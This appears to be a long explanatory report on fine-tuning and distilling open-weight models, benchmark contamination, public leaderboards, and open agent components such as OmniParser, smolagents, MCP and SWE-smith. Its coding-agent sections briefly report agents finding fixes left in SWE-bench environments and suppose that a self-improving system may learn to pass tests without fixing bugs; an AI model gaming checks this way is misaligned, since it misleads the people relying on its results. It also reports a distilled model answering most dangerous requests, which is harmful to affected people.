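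The comparison also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues gave every model the same plain prompt with at most one example, to compare them on equal terms. GPT-4 scored 37.3% on GSM8K this way, although OpenAI had reported 92% in 2023 using prompts with several worked solutions. GPT-4 also scored 1.4 out of 100 at naming the topics of Reuters news articles. It could surely identify what the articles were about, but it probably didn't use the labels the dataset's makers had chosen, which an adapter learns from thousands of examples.

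Part of the 38.7-point average gain over the base models also comes from learning how to present an answer. Untuned models often added explanations or answered "yes" where the dataset had "1". Zhao and colleagues wrote a program to correct for this, but it can't have caught every case. Better formatting is useful to a company whose software has to read the output, but it doesn't mean that the model understands tweets or contracts that much better.

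### Reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with several smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's written-out solutions. It published the weights but not the training data. Hugging Face responded with Open-R1, a project to reproduce the work in public. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the plan was to recreate the small models by distillation, then recreate DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and finally take a base model through the whole process.

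Hugging Face completed the first step in May 2025. Its staff fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 350,000 of R1's solutions in mathematics, programming and science, which they had checked. Training went through the data five times on eight processors. The model card, *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, compares the result with the model of the same size that DeepSeek built from the same Alibaba model. The comparison uses four tests: AIME, a school mathematics competition; MATH-500, a set of easier mathematics problems; GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions with four choices each; and LiveCodeBench, problems from programming contests.

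| Test | Hugging Face's version | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4% | 37.4% |

This was a successful reproduction rather than an improvement. Hugging Face doesn't give scores for the untuned Qwen model, so the table doesn't show how much the training added.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, does allow that comparison. About 50 people at Stanford, the University of Washington, Toyota Research Institute, the start-up Bespoke Labs and other institutions set out to find which training examples teach reasoning best. In more than 1,000 experiments, they changed one part of the data-making process at a time, usually made 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and tested the result.

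Some of the results were surprising. One or two good sources of questions worked better than a mix of 16. Sixteen different answers to the same question were about as useful as answers to 16 different questions. Throwing out wrong answers didn't help noticeably. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although its own average score was lower.

They then trained the final model, OpenThinker3-7B, on 1.2 million solutions they had generated with QwQ-32B. The table compares OpenThinker3-7B with its teacher, QwQ-32B, and with what is evidently the unmodified Qwen model. HMMT is a student mathematics tournament. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult expert questions, and the researchers used only the multiple-choice ones.

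| Test | Before fine-tuning | OpenThinker3-7B | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 2.0% | 42.7% | 47.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 53.7% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3% | 51.7% | 67.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0% | 55.3% | 64.2% |

Fine-tuning closed more than three-quarters of the average gap between the small model and a teacher more than four times its size. The gains in mathematics are especially convincing because the base model can't have seen the questions. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 months before AIME 2025 and HMMT took place in February 2025. Guha and colleagues also removed training examples that resembled test questions, and they didn't use these two competitions or two other tests in their experiments until they had settled on a method.

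These results mostly fit *The False Promise*, though they may seem to contradict it. OpenThinker3-7B improved in mathematics, programming and science, the three subjects in its training data, much as the earlier model improved when it trained on questions like those in the test. OpenThinker3-7B didn't improve on Humanity's Last Exam, which often requires specialised knowledge. Its base model, Qwen2.5, was far better than LLaMA, and its teacher's solutions contained every step of the reasoning, while the ChatGPT conversations used in 2023 had mostly contained finished answers.

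All this took far more computing power than a hobbyist has. Writing the solutions took 22,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, and one training run took 25,000 GPU-hours on the older A100s, or about two days on 512 of them. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the two together would cost $94,000. Each experimental dataset cost about $300 more in fees to DeepSeek, so data for the experiments could have cost up to $300,000 if each one needed a new dataset. At the same rate, Open-R1's 350,000 solutions would have cost about $3,300.

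People can reuse published data without paying to generate it again. The project's second dataset took 600,000 of its million examples from Open-R1. The first model in the series, from Bespoke Labs, trained on 17,000 examples and scored 12.7% on AIME 2025. The next three scored 25.3%, 38.7% and 53.3%. The last model used only a fifth more data than the one before it, so better questions and a better teacher model probably account for most of its improvement.

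### A legal task, and a merged model

Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned a model for a specialised legal task, at a much lower cost. The model had to read a US Supreme Court opinion and label its direction as conservative, liberal or impossible to specify. They had R1 answer 2,000 cases five times each, kept the answers that agreed with the majority for that case, about 8,300 of the 10,000, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them.

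The model's accuracy on 1,520 other cases rose from 27.1% to 81.9%, compared with 73.9% for R1. When the researchers used labels from legal experts instead of the majority vote, accuracy was 82.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. At the price they paid for their other data, 10,000 answers from R1 would have cost about $95.

The untuned model's score of 27.1% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so it must often have failed to answer properly. The tuned model's eight-point lead over R1 is a better measure of what the training added. The small model could outperform its teacher because R1 makes different mistakes on different attempts, and voting removed many of them from the training data. R1 might have caught up with five votes per case too, but a user would then have to pay for five answers instead of the one the small model needs.

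The evidence for merged models is weaker. Anyone whose computer has enough memory could repeat Hitit and colleagues' merge of 12 public versions of Llama-3.1-8B. But the merged model barely improved on the base model, and a user who could test all 12 versions would have been better off choosing the best one. Cao and colleagues found that merging often destroys specialised skills, so it makes sense mainly for someone who needs several related skills in one model and can test each afterwards.

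### How a gain can be false

A model can score higher on a test without becoming more capable. The simplest cause is contamination, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. If a model would normally get a share a of the answers right and has memorised a share c of the test, its score becomes:

score = (1 − c)a + c

A model that would otherwise score 60% on a test will score 64% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. That is enough to explain many of the small gains that uploaders report. But for contamination alone to explain the 40-point gain of Kahana and colleagues' best Mistral-7B version, the model would have to have memorised about two-thirds of the test, which could happen if somebody trained it on the whole set.

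Removing benchmark questions from the fine-tuning data doesn't rule out contamination, because the base model's original training data may have included them, and outsiders can rarely check that data. Fine-tuning can then make the model better at producing answers it had already learned.

Researchers can look for memorised or shallow solutions by changing the details of a problem. Guha and colleagues tested several models on different versions of simple word problems that required the same reasoning. OpenThinker-32B, a larger model from the same project, was right almost every time on two versions and wrong almost every time on another. Other distilled models were similarly erratic, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. On average, the distilled models still beat ordinary models many times their size, so they had learned something from the training, but less than their competition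 scores suggest.

Uploaders can also get a high score without cheating, by making repeated attempts. AIME has 30 questions, so a model that gets each one right half the time will typically score about nine percentage points above or below 50% in a single run. If somebody trains ten equally good versions and reports only the one with the best test score, that score will be about 14 points too high on average.

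*Four weeks of open weights* reports that Qwythos-9B, the model trained on Claude's reasoning, gained an unusually large 34 points on MMLU over its base, but gives no details of the test. A gain that large is possible only if the base scored 66% or less. But the official Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, scored 71.3% on a sample of MMLU questions in Kahana and colleagues' study. The base probably lost points for the format of its answers, as many of the models in *LoRA Land* did.

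Fine-tuning that improves a model in one subject may make it worse in others. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on more ChatGPT conversations lowered some test scores, and suggested that chatty answers had replaced the short ones the tests required. OpenThinker3-7B also gave harmful answers to 55.5% of a set of dangerous requests, compared with 14.5% for the model it started from, although nobody had tried to remove its safeguards.

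It isn't always clear whether a model has lost an ability. When Guha and colleagues added 31,000 science examples to 31,000 programming ones, the score on a set of LiveCodeBench problems fell from 44.6% to 20.2%, but scores on two other programming tests fell by less than two points. A model that had forgotten how to program should have done much worse on all three. Perhaps it had started presenting its code in a way that one checking program couldn't read.

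### The Open LLM Leaderboard

From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face tried to solve some of these problems with a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone could submit an open-weight model, and Hugging Face ran the tests on its own machines with the same settings for every model, so uploaders couldn't invent a score or give their own model a better prompt. The company's evaluation team tested 11,000 models in two years, according to Fourrier, who leads the team.

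The test questions and answers were public, and the ranking was based on average scores across a handful of tests. A hobbyist who wanted to rank first could train on examples that resembled the tests, submit many versions, or merge several models that already ranked high. Merging could also spread contamination, because a merged model can inherit test material its source models memorised, even if the person merging them doesn't know about it.

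In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's original tests with harder ones because many models had reached similar high scores and some showed signs of contamination. The old results are still in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, described the leaderboard as "completed, retired, dead" and recommended other leaderboards for different purposes.

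The most likely reason is that fixed tests soon stop distinguishing between models and that one average can't serve every user. In Guha and colleagues' main comparison, for example, the eight fine-tuned models all scored between 86.8% and 90.2% on MATH-500, although their scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 28.3% to 71.0%. The reasoning models that arrived in early 2025 also write thousands of tokens per answer, so testing every submitted model takes much more compute.

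In Chatbot Arena, the first item on burtenshaw's list, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Visitors make up the questions, so nobody can memorise them in advance, but developers can still tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta did well in the Arena with a version of Llama 4 that turned out to differ from the one it had released. The Arena's operators said, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. They added the public version to the ranking and changed their rules.

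Willison also pointed out that voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, and that a company can test dozens of private versions and keep the one that scores highest. He was discussing criticism from researchers, some of whom had a stake in the matter because they had entered models of their own. But the weakness they described is the one Gudibande and colleagues had found two years earlier, when raters mistook ChatGPT's style for its knowledge.

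### How researchers check results now

No single ranking has replaced the leaderboard. Researchers mostly run their own tests with shared programs, such as lighteval, which Fourrier's team maintains, or Evalchemy, from the OpenThoughts project. The better studies ask each question many times, save some tests until the end, and publish the logs. Hugging Face sampled 64 answers to every AIME question when testing its Open-R1 model. This reduces the random error from nine points for a single run to about one point, although the 30 questions still don't represent all of mathematics.

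Even careful teams can get very different results for the same model on the same test. Hugging Face measured 52.4% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% and reported that OpenThinker3-7B scored 20.5 points higher. With Hugging Face's figure, the lead would be 1.3 points. Elsewhere in their paper, Guha and colleagues give 48.8% for DeepSeek's model, averaged over 43 runs. The 33.2% figure is therefore probably too low, and the improvement over DeepSeek's model in science was probably small.

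Differences in prompts can change scores by this much. Guha and colleagues tested one of NVIDIA's models with a system prompt telling it to reason, and it scored 55.9% on GPQA Diamond. Without a system prompt it scored 23.2%, but its AIME 2024 score rose from 61.3% to 70.0%. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.5% on recent LiveCodeBench problems because it often left out the markers the checking program uses to find where the code begins.

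The most reliable way to compare an original model with a modified one is to test both with the same program and let each use the prompt that suits it. Kahana and colleagues did this by running every model with and without its standing instructions and keeping the better result. But they cut off mathematics answers after 512 tokens, while OpenThinker-7B's correct answers on AIME averaged about 9,000. School problems need far fewer steps than AIME problems, but the limit would still have put a model trained to reason at length at a disadvantage.

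### When a small fine-tuned model beats a larger one

Hugging Face's spring report claims that fine-tuning often quickly narrows the gap between small models and the leading ones, but gives no measurements. The studies suggest this is true mainly for narrow tasks with a fixed form of answer, such as sorting messages into categories or pulling names out of a text. Zhao and colleagues' adapted models usually beat GPT-4 on such tasks but stayed far behind it on programming and general knowledge.

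The user also needs examples with reliable answers, though not necessarily many. Zhao and colleagues found no significant link between the number of training examples and the gain. Their customer-support adapters were trained on 1,245 calls, and the best reached 100%. The legal experiment needed 2,000 cases and no human labels, but its teacher had to be usually right, because a majority vote among wrong answers would have taught the small model the same mistakes.

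Whether fine-tuning pays off often depends on the number of requests. Zhao and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4 on 15,878 database questions would cost about $400, or 2.5 cents each, so a million would have cost about $25,000. Their best fine-tuned model scored about one point lower on the same task. In a separate speed test, one A100 GPU served 25 adapters to 50 simultaneous users, and each request took about three seconds. At that speed, the GPU would handle a million requests in about 17 hours, for around $34 at $2 an hour. The test requests were shorter than the database questions, so the true cost would be higher, but still a tiny fraction of GPT-4's. Prices for large models have fallen a great deal since 2024, so the saving is smaller today. Even at the earlier prices, somebody with 2,000 requests would have saved at most $50, much less than the value of the time needed to prepare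 the data.

Before fine-tuning, it makes sense to try the larger model with a proper prompt that includes examples and describes the labels. GPT-4 did poorly in school mathematics mostly because of its prompt, and an adapter that beat it there would have scored lower than GPT-4 with a few worked solutions in the prompt. On the customer-support calls, GPT-4 scored 100% with a plain prompt, so fine-tuning for that task could lower a company's costs or give it more privacy, but could not improve accuracy.

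## How agent components are shared and combined

Developers publish the parts of an agent separately, so someone can take a parser from Microsoft and a model from Alibaba and run both in software from Hugging Face. This makes agents much easier to build, but it also makes it harder to tell which part is responsible for a good result.

Suppose someone asks an agent to turn on the 7:30 alarm on a phone. The table lists the parts the agent might use and the environment in which a developer could train it.

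| Part | What it takes in | What it gives out | Open example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen parser | A screenshot | A numbered list of buttons, icons and text | OmniParser |
| Planning model | The task, the list and the steps so far | The next action, written as text | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Harness | The model's text | A click or command, then the result for the model to read | smolagents |
| Tool connection | A request to another program | That program's answer | A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server |
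| Training environment | An agent's attempt at a task | A score | SWE-smith |

The parts fit together because they exchange text and images in a few common formats. The model card for Qwen3.8-27B, for example, explains how to run the model behind an interface like OpenAI's. A harness written for an OpenAI model can therefore switch to Qwen by changing little more than the address it sends requests to.

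### How OmniParser reads a screen

In 2024, the best image-reading models could understand a screenshot but were bad at locating things in it. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, could recognise a "Save" button and still give the wrong coordinates for it. Agents that used web browsers avoided this problem by looking up each button's position in the page's code, but many desktop programs and phone apps don't expose that information. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) described a parser from Microsoft that needs only the screenshot.

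OmniParser first runs a detector that draws a box around everything that looks clickable. A separate text-recognition program draws boxes around the words. OmniParser merges the two sets, drops boxes that overlap by more than 90%, and prints a number next to each remaining box. Another small model writes a short description of each icon. The planning model then receives the task, the numbered screenshot and the descriptions, and returns the number of a box. The harness clicks the centre of that box.

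Both of OmniParser's small models are fine-tuned versions of other people's open releases. The detector began as YOLOv8, a general object detector. To train it, Lu and colleagues collected about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages and took the button positions from the pages' code instead of drawing boxes by hand. The icon describer began as BLIP-2, a model that writes captions for pictures. They fine-tuned it on only 7,185 icons that GPT-4o had described, after which it labelled one icon "Settings" instead of calling it a grey and white picture of a gear wheel.

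Lu and colleagues tested OmniParser on ScreenSpot, a set of more than 600 screenshots with instructions that each correspond to one on-screen element. They also tested versions that replaced their own detector with Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector.

| Set-up | Correct element |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | 16.2% |
| GPT-4V with numbered boxes, general-purpose detector | 58.4% |
| The same, with descriptions of icons and text | 68.7% |
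| The same, with the fine-tuned detector | 73.0% |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from having GPT-4V choose a numbered box instead of predicting coordinates. The fine-tuned detector added only 4.3 points on average, but it raised accuracy on desktop icons from 44.9% to 63.6%, even though it was trained only on web pages.

The last two scores are probably somewhat too high. According to the paper's appendix, the icons used to train the describer came from the ScreenSpot screenshots, so its training data included the icons in the test. The training data didn't include the instructions or the correct answers, but the describer might do worse on unfamiliar programs. The same problem affects a smaller test, also based on ScreenSpot screenshots, in which GPT-4V had to match 112 instructions to numbered boxes. Descriptions raised its accuracy from 70.5% to 93.8%, and the gain was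 largest on crowded screens.

Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people recorded on real websites, is a fairer test. The researchers gave GPT-4V the recorded steps so far and checked whether its next step matched the person's. With OmniParser, it chose correctly 36.5% to 42.0% of the time, depending on the kind of task. The best GPT-4V agent that read the pages' code scored between 32.4% and 40.2%. MindAct, an older and much smaller system trained on Mind2Web, also read the code and did about as well as OmniParser, with 38.9% to 39.6%. However, the paper gives MindAct identical figures for two of the three kinds of task, so at least one may be a copying error.

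Finishing a task is much harder than getting one step right. An agent that got each step right 42% of the time would complete a five-step task about 1.3% of the time, if the steps were independent. Microsoft's release post, *OmniParser for pure vision-based GUI agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reports that an agent using OmniParser and GPT-4V got the best result at the time on Windows Agent Arena, which tests whole tasks in Windows. The test's makers put that result at 19.5% of tasks, compared with 74.5% for people.

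Some of the remaining errors came from GPT-4V and some from the parser. GPT-4V failed the alarm task, where the screen showed seven alarms with identical switches. OmniParser gave all the switches the same description, so GPT-4V picked the wrong one, though a better planning model might work out which to press. In another task, the agent had to click the word "MORE", but OmniParser had drawn one box around a longer stretch of text. Even a better planning model couldn't have clicked the word, because the harness always clicks the centre of the chosen box, and "MORE" was not at the centre. The icon describer also looks at each icon separately, so it mistook the three dots of a "More information" button for a loading indicator.

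### From the trending list to other people's agents

OmniParser reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list on 29 October 2024, according to a copy of the project's release notes on the Chinese code-hosting site GitLink. VentureBeat's *Microsoft's agentic AI tool OmniParser rockets up the open source charts* reported that Delangue said it was the first agent-related model to do so. Anthropic had released a closed tool for controlling computers the same month, which probably increased interest in an open alternative.

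Microsoft designed the parser to work with other companies' models. Microsoft Research's handout *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (January 2025) recommends the parser to people who want a computer-using agent but can't afford to fine-tune a model. It reports that the parser also improved the ScreenSpot scores of two open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-V and Meta's Llama-3.2-V. In February 2025, Microsoft released a second version of the parser together with OmniTool, a ready-made Windows system that an agent can control. Users can connect OmniTool to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

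The new version describes icons with a different captioning model, Florence-2, and gives it smaller images, which cut processing time by 60%, to about 0.6 seconds per screenshot on a data-centre GPU. In *OmniParser V2*, Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues also reported results on ScreenSpot Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software with tiny icons. GPT-4o scored 39.6% with the parser and 0.8% without it. The parser mostly made up for GPT-4o's inability to give exact coordinates, and the combination still chose wrongly three times out of five.

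Other researchers soon tested OmniParser against their own work. *UI-E2I-Synth* (2025), a paper on training models to find items on a screen, uses nearly the same prompt that Lu and colleagues had given GPT-4V. OmniParser had 5,400 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in January 2025, and the tracking site SourcePulse later counted 24,805. Mixpeek, a company that sells search tools for images and video, reports about 85,000 downloads a month for the second version. A popular language model gets millions, though a parser is useful to far fewer people.

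People also upload their own copies. Lakshya14agarwal3's copy of Microsoft's *OmniParser-v2* has a configuration file that Hugging Face can't read, and the loading instructions on its page allow the repository to run its own code on the user's computer. A user who finds such a copy in a search has no reason to choose it over Microsoft's original.

OmniParser's release notes show little sign of the quick community improvements that VentureBeat predicted. They list an update with better detection of small icons in November 2024, version 2 three months later, and a new detector in July 2026. The new detector has a more permissive licence than the old ones, which may matter more to companies than its accuracy. Outsiders may have done more, since release notes can leave out work in other projects, but the available record suggests that people mostly used OmniParser in their own agents and left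 the improvements to Microsoft.

### Models that don't need a parser

By 2025, developers were training single models to take a screenshot as input and output click coordinates directly. A parser like OmniParser adds a step and can lose information, such as which switch is next to which alarm. A model trained to click using the whole screenshot can avoid both problems, but the training costs money.

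ByteDance released the UI-TARS model in three sizes in January 2025. It takes a screenshot and the task history as input, and outputs brief reasoning followed by an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. OSWorld tests how well agents use ordinary programs on a virtual computer. With a limit of 50 steps, the largest version of UI-TARS completed 24.6% of its tasks, compared with 22.0% for Anthropic's Claude.

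ByteDance kept UI-TARS's training data private, but OpenCUA, a project led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, published nearly everything. Its team built a program that records people's screens, clicks and keystrokes, and used it to collect about 22,600 tasks in more than 200 programs and websites. Anyone can train another agent on these recordings. A model then wrote out the reasoning behind each recorded step, so the trained agent could imitate the reasoning as well as the clicks. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the test, and a later 72-billion-parameter version scored 45.0%.

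Microsoft's Fara-7B, released in November 2025, is small enough to run on a good personal computer. Microsoft used a team of AI agents rather than people to produce about 145,000 examples of completed web tasks. Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, compared with 66.4% for a UI-TARS model of the same size. It also took about 16 steps per task, while the UI-TARS model took about 41.

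All three projects fine-tuned vision models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so Qwen's lead as a base model extends to agents. It is less clear whether Fara-7B uses OmniParser. Microsoft's catalogue entry *OmniParser V2* lists Fara-7B among the agents that OmniParser powers, but Microsoft said when it announced Fara-7B that the model predicts coordinates directly and doesn't rely on a separate model to parse the screen. The catalogue entry may refer to an earlier stage, such as producing the training data, or may be wrong.

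These scores would be hard to compare even if they came from the same test. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined OSWorld in 2025 and found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks. It also found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks using only terminal commands. WebVoyager depends on websites that change from month to month, and another model usually decides whether the agent succeeded. A five-point difference between agents tested by different teams may mean nothing. The scores are also old. The leading closed models matched people on OSWorld in early 2026, completing about 72% of its tasks.

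### smolagents and MCP

smolagents is a Python library that Hugging Face released at the end of 2024. It is a deliberately small harness, with about a thousand lines of code at its core when it came out. The user chooses a model and a set of tools, and smolagents runs them together as an agent.

Most harnesses have the model request one tool at a time in a fixed format, but smolagents normally has it write a short Python program. To find the cheapest of ten flights, an agent in an ordinary harness might make ten requests. In smolagents, the model can write a loop that checks all ten flights in one step and prints only the cheapest. Running such a program is risky because it can do anything the computer allows, so Hugging Face recommends using an isolated environment, or sandbox.

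Users can publish a finished agent on the hub as a Space, with its tools, its standing instructions and a simple interface. Someone else can then load the agent in a line or two of code and give it a different model. Because the tools are programs, loading them means running a stranger's code.

Before MCP, each harness needed its own connector for each outside service, such as a calendar or a database, so connecting 10 harnesses to 20 services could take 200 connectors. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a common format that each harness and each service needs to support only once. Connecting the same 10 harnesses and 20 services then takes 30 implementations.

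When an agent starts, its harness gets a list of tools from each MCP server, with each tool's name, description and inputs, and adds it to the model's prompt. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs. The harness sends these to the server and adds the result to the next prompt. The model doesn't need special training for each new service, but it does need to interpret the descriptions and fill in the inputs correctly. The descriptions also take up space in the prompt, so connecting an agent to dozens of servers can slow it down and lead to mistakes.

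A developer can turn a Gradio Space into an MCP server by changing one setting. Hugging Face users can filter Spaces by MCP compatibility, so someone who needs an image generator for an agent can search for one much as they would search for a model. The parser, model and tools can then all come from the hub, without any direct contact between their developers.

### Training coding agents in public

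Coding agents are easier to train than computer-using agents because a program's tests can check the result automatically, but training tasks are scarce. Each task needs a software project with a known bug, an isolated computer with the required software installed, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed. Building a task by hand takes hours.

SWE-smith, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere released in 2025, creates bug-fixing tasks by breaking working Python projects. It installs each project once, then introduces bugs in many ways, for instance by asking a model to rewrite a function with a subtle mistake. If a change makes a test fail, SWE-smith keeps it as a task and has a model write a bug report like one a user might send. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects.

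The team ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks in a harness called SWE-agent and kept 5,016 successful attempts. They used these to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. As with OpenThoughts, the small model learned from a stronger model's written examples. Because every example came from SWE-agent, it also learned to work in that particular harness.

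Later projects also used reinforcement learning. In July 2025, Agentica, a group that began at Berkeley, and the cloud company Together AI trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 coding tasks without examples from a stronger model. The trained model solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on the first try. With the same weights but far more computation, it solved 59% when the agent made 16 attempts at each problem and another program picked the best.

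Some teams build models for a single task, such as JetBrains Research's *PIPer-8B*, which writes the commands that install a software project and its dependencies. A model that does this well could help other people prepare the environments in which they train coding agents. PIPer-8B's page links to the two datasets used to train it, one for supervised fine-tuning and one for reinforcement learning.

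SWE-bench Verified has well-known faults. Its tasks come from only 12 popular Python projects, and almost half the tasks come from one of them, the web framework Django. The fixes have been public for years, so recent models have probably seen some of them in training. In 2025, people also noticed that agents could sometimes find the correct fix in the project's later history, which the test's makers had left in the test environment by mistake. These faults affect rankings of different base models more than comparisons of one model before and after fine-tuning, because the original model has seen the same public code.

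All these projects kept the harness fixed while they trained the model. Ornith-1.0, which the company DeepReinforce released in June 2026, changes both. According to *Four weeks of open weights*, reinforcement learning improves the solution and the scaffold that guides the attempt at the same time. "Scaffold" here means roughly the harness, or at least the part that decides how to approach a task. If the tests pass, the training program can reward the approach along with the code. A model trained this way could learn, for example, to run the tests before editing anything in an unfamiliar project.

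DeepReinforce claims the best results among open models of its size on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. *Four weeks of open weights* repeats the claim without giving scores, so it is impossible to say how much the scaffold contributed. Finding out would require running the trained model in an ordinary harness and an ordinary model in Ornith's scaffold. A system that can change its own methods may also learn to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

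The 35-billion-parameter version of Ornith still had 1.14 million downloads in its first month, and its official quantised copies had 1.79 million. It had only 400 likes, a tenth as many as GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 had less than half as many downloads. Ornith fits on hardware that many developers own, and automated coding systems may have downloaded it repeatedly.

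### Fitting a model to one harness

A developer can also keep the harness unchanged and train the model to suit it. Two harnesses may both let a model edit a file, but one may require the numbers of the lines to be changed, while the other requires the exact old text followed by the new text. A model trained mostly with line numbers will make mistakes in the second harness even if it can work out how to fix a bug. Fine-tuning on successful sessions from the second harness should reduce these mistakes.

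Qwen3.8-27B-pi-adapted appears to be a model of this kind. An account called harness-hub uploaded it on 16 November 2026, and its name seems to refer to Pi, a small open-source harness for coding agents. EconoTimes reported that four days later it had a trending score of 265, tied with the fourth-placed model and ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, the model it was made from, which had 238. The score measures recent likes and activity, so it is evidence of interest but doesn't show whether the adaptation worked. EconoTimes gives no test results for the model and describes it only as a repackaged or adapted version of the original.

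Changing the harness probably brings only a modest gain for a model that is already good at using tools. One developer reported that an earlier model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 90.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a harness based on Anthropic's Claude Code and 87.4% with Alibaba's own harness. The difference is 13 problems out of 500, some of which could be luck, and nobody seems to have checked the runs. The harness is likely to matter more for weaker models, because they more often get the format of a request wrong.

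DeepSWE, a software-engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn report, runs every model in the same harness. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both open-weight models, each solved 69% of its tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, and the leader solved 74%. These scores are so close that a harness that suited one model slightly better could change the order. A shared harness removes the advantage a developer gets from testing a model in its own software, but it isn't neutral, because some models will have been trained with more similar software than others.

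An adapted model also ties its user to the harness. If Pi changes the way it edits files, the adaptation may stop helping or do harm, and somebody will have to retrain the model. A company that runs thousands of coding tasks a day in one harness may still find adaptation worthwhile. For most individuals, adding a few examples to the harness's instructions is a cheaper first step.

### Agents as users of the hub

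Agents now search Hugging Face for models, download datasets, start training runs and upload the results themselves. Clients that identified themselves as agents created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. These included about 6,500 Spaces, up from around 3,000 in April, according to 凤凰网's summary of Reynolds's autumn report.

Most of their new repositories must have been models and datasets. The site gained about 200,000 repositories a month on average between January and October. A seventh of that is about 29,000, and the 6,500 Spaces would be less than a quarter of those.

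Apps for agents, tools and MCP made up about 20% of the new Spaces that people and agents created between January and September 2026, up from 3% in 2024. Both percentages exclude Spaces that Hugging Face couldn't classify. Some of the increase may come from changes in how developers describe their apps. A chatbot with a search tool, for example, might have counted as an ordinary chatbot in 2024 and as an agent in 2026, but the increase is too large for such changes to be the whole explanation.

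The change has been larger on GitHub, where agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to GitHub's annual survey, as reported in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). The figures for the two sites measure different things, since an agent can propose many changes to one project without creating a repository, but both have risen.

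Hugging Face also publishes a dataset showing each agent harness's share of the requests. When a program uses the company's Python library inside a known harness, the library detects the harness from settings on the user's computer and adds the harness's name to each request. The table shows some of the shares.

| Harness | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
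| Codex (OpenAI) | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| Cursor's command-line tool | 9.0% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| Pi | – | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Unknown | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% |

Claude Code's share of users fell from 54% to 6% in May, while the share of users with an unknown harness rose from 6% to 54%. Most likely, the library stopped recognising Claude Code for a time and counted its requests as unknown. Claude Code almost certainly didn't lose those users. Hugging Face warns against comparisons with April, when it introduced the system, and recommends starting from May, but the large unknown share makes May a poor starting point too.

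The dataset misses any agent that contacts the hub without the Python library, for example through ordinary web requests. It gives only percentages, so a harness's share can fall even if its requests double. Each program also reports its own name, which a developer can change or remove.

The figure of one new repository in seven seems likely to depend on the same labels, in which case the true share that agents create is probably higher. Neither figure separates cases in which an agent chose what to build from those in which a person made the decision and the agent only carried it out, as when someone types "upload this model" into Claude Code.

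### ML-Intern

In April 2026, Hugging Face also released its own agent, ML-Intern, which automates much of the process its users follow to fine-tune models. The user describes a goal, such as making a small model better at science questions. ML-Intern looks for relevant papers, finds their datasets on the hub, and checks the quality of the examples. It writes a training program, runs it on rented GPUs, and tests the result. If the score is disappointing, it looks for the cause and tries again.

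In Hugging Face's own demonstration, ML-Intern raised the score of the base version of Qwen3-1.7B on the GPQA science questions from about 10% to 32% in less than ten hours. The company compared this with about 23% for Claude Code on the same task. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that scores 10% must often be failing to answer in the required format. ML-Intern clearly trained the model to answer in that format, but a final score only 7 points above guessing suggests that the model learned little science.

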